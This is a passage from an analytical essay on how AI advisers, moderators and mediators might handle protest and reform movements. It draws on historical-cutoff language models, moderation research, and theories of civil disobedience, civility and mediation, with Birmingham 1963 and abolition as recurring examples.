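The alternative is to use a model whose training data ends before the outcome. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a chatbot trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one trained on books, parliamentary debates and court records that end in 1913. Either could process documents from Birmingham without any prior information about King. Their training data runs too late for abolition, however, as does that of the other history models Luo and colleagues compared, including one trained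 on texts from 1800 to 1875. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reaches further back, with 18 models covering nine centuries, but they are spaced too far apart to separate the month before the 1835 mailings from the month after.

Later knowledge also leaks in through wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books. When someone asked talkie who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws, so its judgments about Flint are doubtful. Luo and colleagues tested for leaks by measuring the probability that various models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The history models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities changed little.

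A model also has to be trained to hold a conversation, and that training can bias the behavior the test is meant to measure. Levine and colleagues trained talkie partly on etiquette books and letter-writing manuals, then had a modern Claude model rate its answers. If talkie's advice to an organizer was to be more polite, that advice might come from the manuals. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, accepting a training answer only if its words, apart from common function words such as "the" and "this", came from the historical source text.

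Even a well-sealed model may represent its period poorly. Underwood and colleagues wrote 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, and found no model whose answers were fully persuasive. Models trained only on historical text were best at judging which answers were probable, but were worse than commercial models at writing their own answers, which an assistant has to do. The questions also show how much people within one period disagreed, so there is no single answer to what a model from 1922 would advise. An Indian nationalist historian, writing that year, credited Indians themselves with introducing Western education to their country, whereas a British colonial commission had credited the politician Thomas Macaulay.

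Surviving texts represent some people better than others. Göttlich and colleagues relay a warning that models trained on historical texts inherit the gaps in archives and can reproduce old hierarchies. For abolition the gap is enormous, partly because of laws against teaching enslaved people to read. An AI that counted full costs but learned about slavery from the printed record of 1835 would have drawn mostly on accounts by free people.

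### The nearest existing study

Nobody appears to have published a test of de-escalation advice on past reform campaigns. The closest work is *Time Machine Experiments*, in which Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) studied how a model from the past affects people today. They randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants then tried to predict the model's moral judgments, for example about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can support the household.

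Before the conversation, people in both groups thought morals had declined over the past century. Those who talked with talkie then lowered their rating of how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. The GPT-5.5 group's rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Participants often challenged talkie because it endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups. Condorcet's plan for ending slavery had the same flaw, and an assistant from 1930 might have it too if someone asked about a sit-in.

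Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements that a test of a campaign would also have to meet, though the experiment did not involve one. Researchers must document which texts the model learned from and show that no part of the finished system gives it information from after its cutoff. They must record how they chose the questions and answers, since selective choices could create the contrast they report. They also need a suitable comparison. Talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in size, style and ability as well as in their cutoff dates, so the experiment cannot show that the cutoff alone caused the result.

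Yakura and colleagues also propose training two versions of a 1930 model up to 1950, one of them on records that omit the Second World War. They concede that no historical record exists to check the altered version against. There is also no record of a Birmingham campaign with an AI adviser. Researchers could learn what the system would have told King, but they would still have to make the kind of guess Brown warns about, which is what the merchants and Connor would have done next.

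The comparison problem is easier to solve, because Levine and colleagues also trained a model with the same design as talkie on text from today's web. Researchers could give both models the same disguised documents and ask whether the sit-ins should go ahead. If the modern model's answer was yes and talkie's was to wait, the difference would come mostly from their training text, which for the modern model includes writing since 1963 about who was right.

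## Could an AI restrain violence without protecting injustice?

An AI that advises people in a conflict must answer before anyone knows which causes later generations will admire, just as people in April 1963 had to judge the Birmingham campaign without knowing how it would be remembered. Its developer could have it judge each cause, stay neutral between causes, or judge only how people behave and what circumstances they face.

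### Judging the cause

Sometimes a good campaign differs from a bad one only in its cause, as with the boycotts of segregated buses in Montgomery and integrated schools in New Orleans. People could tell the two apart without hindsight, since anyone in 1960 could see that the white parents boycotting the New Orleans schools wanted to keep Black children out.

But people later reject many causes that look right at the time. An AI built on respectable white opinion in 1835 would probably have backed the postmasters who withheld abolitionist mail, and one built in 1919 might have backed Prohibition. A company whose AI favored certain movements could give them better plans and more lenient moderation in thousands of conflicts at once, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. Governments would also press the company to favor their own side. If people knew that a mediator had taken sides, those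 it opposed would stop listening to it, even when it was trying to prevent a killing.

### Staying neutral between causes

A neutral AI does not have to be right about politics. The legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt gives a related argument for punishing justified and unjustified lawbreakers alike. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, any principle that officials use to excuse justified lawbreaking will sometimes excuse unjustified lawbreaking too, and even when officials choose correctly, other people may draw the wrong lesson.

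Whether neutrality protects injustice depends on the rule the AI applies to everyone. A rule against helping anyone break a law or interrupt a business favors the people who wrote the laws and own the businesses. If the AI instead helps anyone organize a boycott, it favors whichever side can mobilize more people, which in New Orleans was the white majority. The second rule does less to preserve existing arrangements, but it would not have protected the four girls from the crowds unless the AI also refused to help with intimidation.

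### Judging conduct and circumstances

An AI could instead ask who is getting hurt, whether the people with a grievance can vote or sue, and whether each side has kept its promises. People who disagree about segregation can still agree that a merchant took down a Jim Crow sign and then put it back up.

This approach is not fully neutral, because someone has to decide whose circumstances matter. A South Carolinian in 1835 who didn't count enslaved people might have said that everyone with a grievance could petition the legislature. The AI therefore needs at least one moral commitment, that everyone affected by an arrangement counts. Slaveholders would have rejected it, but it assumes much less than a list of approved movements would and leaves most political questions open.

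Judging conduct and circumstances seems the best of these options, if the criteria work. The table tests five criteria, mostly on difficult cases.

| Criterion | A just campaign | An unjust campaign |
|---|---|---|
| The campaigners do not use violence against people | Revolt in Jamaica, 1831–32: not met | Parents' school boycott, New Orleans, 1960: met by the boycott itself |
| Legal channels are closed to them | Selma, 1965: met | Massive resistance in Virginia, 1956–59: not met |
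| They are the weaker side | Flint, 1937: met | New Orleans parents: met against the federal courts, not against the four girls |
| They act openly and accept the penalty | Hiding people who had escaped from slavery: not met | George Wallace blocking a door at the University of Alabama, 1963: open, but he paid no penalty |
| They do not deny others equal standing | Douglass's speech, 1852: met | Calhoun's defense of slavery in the Senate: not met |

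The violence criterion works better as a guide to which acts an AI should discourage than as a way to judge causes, where it would lead us to misjudge both campaigns. An AI that refused to help anyone plan an injury would have refused Samuel Sharpe's followers in Jamaica, which is a real drawback because slavery itself rested on violence. But an assistant would rarely know enough to recognize a case like Jamaica, and the men who bombed Birmingham's churches would have claimed the same exception. The AI also has to refuse planters, police and company guards, or it will restrain only one side.

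Access to legal channels clearly distinguishes Selma from Virginia. Few Black residents of Selma could vote, while white Virginians elected the legislature that closed the schools. The test has to be access rather than results, because Virginia's segregationists could also complain that the courts kept ruling against them. Relative power is a less reliable test, since almost any group can find a stronger opponent.

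### Rawls's conditions

John Rawls proposed stricter conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies. To be justified, it must target a serious and long-standing injustice, appeal to widely accepted principles and be a last resort. Minority groups with similar grievances should also coordinate so that they do not undermine one another's appeals.

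Critics reply that campaigners can always try legal methods one more time, so nobody reaches a last resort. Rawls answers that campaigners need not keep trying if earlier attempts have shown the majority to be immovable or apathetic. Birmingham's protesters met that standard fairly well, after a broken promise and nine years waiting for the schools to desegregate.

The requirement to appeal to accepted principles would cause more trouble for an AI. Rawls thought that racial segregation clearly violated such principles but that economic inequality did not. An assistant that followed him might have refused to help with the Poor People's Campaign. Abolitionists often tried to change common moral beliefs instead of appealing to them, so the assistant would have been least helpful early in their movement. The coordination requirement would let the assistant tell one group to wait until another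 had finished, which is hard to justify to people who are being beaten.

### Must disobedience be civil?

The openness criterion, one of King's own limits, fails badly when applied to escapes from slavery. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *A Duty to Resist* describes helping runaways as necessarily uncivil, because helpers had to act in secret and avoid punishment.

Delmas (2021), in *Uncivil disobedience in an uncivil society*, argues that disobedience can be justified even if it is covert, evasive, offensive or violent. Opponents often say that such tactics backfire, but she answers that their evidence mostly concerns violence and does little to show that secrecy backfires. Doctors who secretly provide contraception where it is illegal, for example, do not seem to have turned the public against their cause. She also points out that uncivil protesters may not be trying to persuade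 anyone, as when abolitionists fought off a slave patrol to keep people free that night.

Delmas is convincing about secrecy but less so about confrontation. Her main example of successful confrontation is ACT UP, the AIDS protest group that stormed offices and spattered walls with fake blood. The group drew attention to the epidemic, but one success cannot show how often such tactics work, and in the French climate experiment, extreme actions lowered support for the cause.

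Delmas also thinks the belief that a tactic will backfire can be self-fulfilling. If people expect the tactic to put others off, they stay away, and the campaign fails. She does not measure this effect, but an AI that gave thousands of potential marchers the same warning could produce it. An assistant would do better to say which tactic puts off which audience, and how good the evidence is.

### A low standard of civility

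In a 2022 interview with Jamie Boulding, the political theorist Teresa Bejan defends civility as a minimal standard, distinct from politeness, that keeps disagreements verbal. In her view, a civil person has to tolerate other people's incivility and keep talking to them. Her model is Roger Williams, the seventeenth-century founder of Rhode Island, who insulted his opponents' religions but continued to argue with them.

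The Immanent Frame's *Power and civility* (2017) summarizes Bejan's contrast of Williams with Thomas Hobbes and John Locke. Under Hobbes's "civil silence", people give up disagreement so that they can differ in peace. Locke's "civil charity" lets them disagree but requires them to give up some of their differences. A filter that deletes every heated post enforces something like Hobbes's silence, while an assistant that rewrites a demand until it sounds generous to the other side is closer to Locke. An AI that followed Williams would leave most insults alone and step in when someone tried to exclude an opponent from the conversation.

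Critics object that calls for civility weigh most on people with little power. In The Immanent Frame's *Mere Civility* (2017), Bejan concedes that accusing a president of incivility is different from accusing someone protesting racial oppression. She still thinks people with deep disagreements need mere civility to live together. That may be right, but the stronger side loses very little by talking indefinitely. Birmingham's merchants were willing to talk in 1962, but their lunch counters stayed segregated.

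Elizabeth Anderson defended contention in the fight against slavery, but in *Can We Talk?* she argues that harassment, disinformation and mass shaming make rival groups compete for esteem. People then hear any complaint as an attack on their group and resist the facts to avoid blame. White Southerners reacted to abolitionist mail in much this way. Her argument supports directing anger at a law or an official instead of a whole group, though Douglass deliberately shamed his whole audience.

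### Incivility and intolerance

*Does algorithmic content moderation promote democratic discourse?* (Oh and Downey, 2025) argues that AI moderators should leave incivility alone and focus on intolerance, meaning speech that denies other people equal political standing. Oh and Downey tested Perspective API, Google software that scores comments for "toxicity", on more than 1.8 million tweets about Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum and more than 6 million American tweets about abortion from 2020.

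Oh and Downey found that the software detected rudeness much better than intolerance. It relied heavily on slurs and missed many hateful posts that used humor or intellectual language. It also gave higher toxicity scores to tweets by women and by supporters of abortion rights. But the researchers identified incivility and intolerance with word lists and used software to infer users' genders, so individual classifications may be wrong. The higher scores could also mean that those users swore more. In that case, the scores could still be accurate measures of rudeness, but a rule against rudeness would remove more of one side's posts.

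Oh and Downey's distinction gives little guidance about a wage dispute or a ban on alcohol, where neither side has to deny anyone's equality. An AI using it would also still have to judge causes. Oh and Downey treat supporters of abortion rights as marginalized voices, while opponents of abortion would say that it is fetuses who have no voice. If an AI settled that question to decide whose anger to allow, it would be choosing which movement to favor.

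The public may want little moderation of either threats or intolerance. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 5,130 and then 3,734 Americans read posts containing incivility, intolerance or violent threats against various groups. A narrow majority wanted the post removed or the account suspended only when the post threatened violence against a minority group. Few people wanted action against incivility or intolerance. Popular opinion doesn't determine what is right, and the targets of intolerance are often too few to change a poll's result. But the finding suggests that a rule against threats would be much easier to defend to both sides than a rule against intolerance.

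### Mediation between unequal parties

Mediators have argued for decades about what to do when one party is much stronger. Adam Curle, a British Quaker who helped mediate in the Nigerian civil war, proposed a sequence in *Making Peace* (1971). If the weaker side is barely aware of its situation, it first needs education. Once aware but still weak, it needs confrontation, which need not be violent, to gain enough power for the other side to take it seriously. Negotiation comes next. On this account, mediation in Birmingham would have been too early in September 1962, when the merchants could break their promise with little consequence, but timely in May 1963.

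An AI mediator could apply Curle's sequence by asking what each side will lose if the talks fail, and whether the weaker side can restart its protest if the stronger side breaks its word, as the marchers could after the Community Relations Service's bargain at Selma. However, no formula determines when power is equal enough for talks, and people may die if the mediator waits too long.

The legal scholar Owen Fiss objected to settlement more broadly in *Against Settlement* (1984). A poor party may settle because it needs money immediately or cannot pay for a trial, so its consent means little. Fiss also thought courts exist to give force to public values, and that the parties can make peace without achieving justice. His examples included school desegregation, where a settlement might bring calm without racial equality.

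Carrie Menkel-Meadow, a law professor and mediator, defended some settlements in *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (1995). She argued that a dispute belongs first to the people in it, who may want remedies that a court can't order, and that trials favor parties with money and experience. The 1963 Birmingham settlement partly supports her view, because it promised quicker results than the courts had produced. But it reached only one city's stores, while the Civil Rights Act gave people in every state a right they could enforce.

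The anthropologist Laura Nader, who worried about harmony as an ideal, studied a Zapotec village in Mexico where people valued compromise. In *Harmony Ideology* (1990), she traced that ideal partly to missionaries and colonial rule. She also argued that Americans turned to mediation in the 1970s partly in reaction to the lawsuits and rights claims of the previous decade. That motive is hard to prove, because crowded courts could also explain the change. The village complicates her argument too, because its people used their reputation for harmony to keep the state out of their affairs, which suggests that harmony can protect a weak community from outsiders even while it discourages complaints inside the community.

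Some mediators accepted much of this criticism and changed their approach to mediation instead of abandoning it. James Laue, who had worked for the Community Relations Service, and Gerald Cormick argued in 1978 that nobody who intervenes in a community dispute is neutral. They thought a mediator should help the less powerful side take part effectively, and should stay away if mediation would only weaken that side. An AI mediator could likewise decline to start such talks and explain why. Developers might resist this because a declined mediation looks like a failure in a product's statistics.

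### Stopping threats and leaving anger alone

An AI moderator could remove threats of violence and leave angry posts in place. That policy would have allowed almost everything that Garrison, Douglass and King published. The moderator would have to distinguish threats of injury from threats of disruption. King's plan to shut down Washington involved no threat of bloodshed, but a crude classifier could flag it as violent.

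An AI would also need to recognize polite threats. A Southern banker could calmly tell a Black farmer that he would lose his loan if he registered to vote. Software that looked for anger would have allowed the banker's warning and flagged the farmer's angry reply. Officials' threats should count too, because a police chief can announce violence in the language of public order.

### Recording grievances beside hostility

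A system that tracks hostility could also track unresolved complaints. Its entry for Birmingham in late 1962 would have shown fewer demonstrations, but also the merchants' broken promise. A mediator who saw both would be less likely to call the city peaceful. To avoid picking a side, the system could also record white residents' complaints and any checkable facts each side offered.

White leaders in Greensboro mistook silence for satisfaction, and an AI meant to restrain violence should not do the same. In an essay for the Kroc Institute, the technology ethicist Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat draws on his research with religious minorities in Bangladesh, where fear of retaliation affects whether people speak online at all. He wants regulators to ask platforms whether the people most at risk are withdrawing, instead of counting how many posts the platforms remove.

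A list of grievances could itself endanger people. In 1956 Alabama demanded the names of the NAACP's members in the state, and the organization refused because it feared reprisals. A grievance record should therefore hold totals and documents rather than names, and no government should be able to use it to find people who complained. Nobody seems to have tested such a record in a real conflict.

### Reporting disagreement

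An AI can show people where they disagree without writing a joint statement for them. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, built a prototype called CONSIDER to do this. They criticize tools that count a move toward the middle of a scale as success, because someone who moves from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered or may just be tired.

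A CONSIDER user chooses a topic such as abortion or war, answers a language model's questions about what they believe, why, and how strongly, and corrects the model's summary of their views. A second model then writes a profile of someone who disagrees, including their values and the commitments they won't give up. The profile stays fixed to keep the AI from drifting toward the user's opinions. Another model argues from the profile and tries to separate disputes about facts from conflicts of values. Finally, the system lists where the two positions agree and differ, and rates the user's "epistemic humility".

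In February 2026, sixteen experts tried CONSIDER and discussed the risks that people might come to prefer arguing with a machine or that the argument might harden their opinions. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether CONSIDER clarifies anyone's values, so the evidence so far shows only that such a tool can be built.

The humility rating would be a problem in some of the most important conflicts. Douglass refused to treat slavery as an open question, so he would presumably have scored badly. CONSIDER assumes that several coherent moral views can support opposing positions. That assumption suits many disputes, but a system that applied it to every dispute would have presented the defense of slavery as a respectable moral view. The tool also works with only one person at a time. It might have helped a Birmingham merchant understand a boycott, but it would not have given him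 a reason to settle it.

### Repair before exclusion

A moderator that never excludes anyone cannot protect people from harassment. Goddard (2024), in *Assessing the quality of online dialogue*, proposes "norm repair", in which moderators respond to rule-breaking with warnings and a chance to do better. Heitmayer (2026) supports this model with interviews of 32 Reddit moderators who together oversaw 123 forums. The moderators used warnings and temporary bans to find out who would change, and excluded people who repeatedly refused to repair what they had done, which the moderators considered "bad faith".

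The interviews are good evidence of how moderators understand their work. They do not measure whether repair leads to better discussions, and banned users might describe the process differently. Heitmayer also found that moderators were willing to sacrifice equal participation to keep bad-faith users out.

Repair works better for a user who insults someone in a bad moment than for a protester who breaks a rule on principle and intends to do it again. Christabel Pankhurst would have ignored a warning about interrupting meetings, and her persistence would have counted as bad faith under this definition. An AI moderator could reduce the problem by letting people challenge the rule itself with a human reviewer, and by permanently excluding people only for threats and harassment.

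In *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools*, Doan and Seering (2025) studied apology as another form of repair. They built ApoloBot, which helps members of communities on the chat platform Discord apologize after causing harm, and interviewed moderators about it in two rounds. An apology can help two people who will go on sharing a forum. In a political conflict, the AI would first have to decide who owed an apology, and if it looked only at the latest rude message, it could ask the wrong side to apologize.

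### The Disagreement Lab

*The Disagreement Lab* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) announced live sessions between October and December on four tools of this kind. Civil Disco lets people practice with an AI debate partner before they talk to a human opponent. Sway pairs students who disagree and has an AI help them examine their reasons. Frankly runs video discussions for groups of four to six without a human facilitator, and HeadOn matches people across political and national divides. The organizers also ask where AI smooths over real differences or creates artificial agreement. They are right to worry about this in a tool that might one day mediate a conflict.

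The announcement contains plans and questions, not results. Its most specific evidence comes from Sway's founder, Simon Cullen, who says nearly half the participants in almost 14,000 conversations were surprised by the quality of the other side's reasoning. Sway counts a conversation as successful if the students understood each other's reasons, even if neither changed their mind. That is a better goal than calm for its own sake. But Cullen gives no comparison with students who talked without the AI, and his figure comes from private conversations at schools and universities, where neither student controlled the other's job, vote or seat at a lunch counter.
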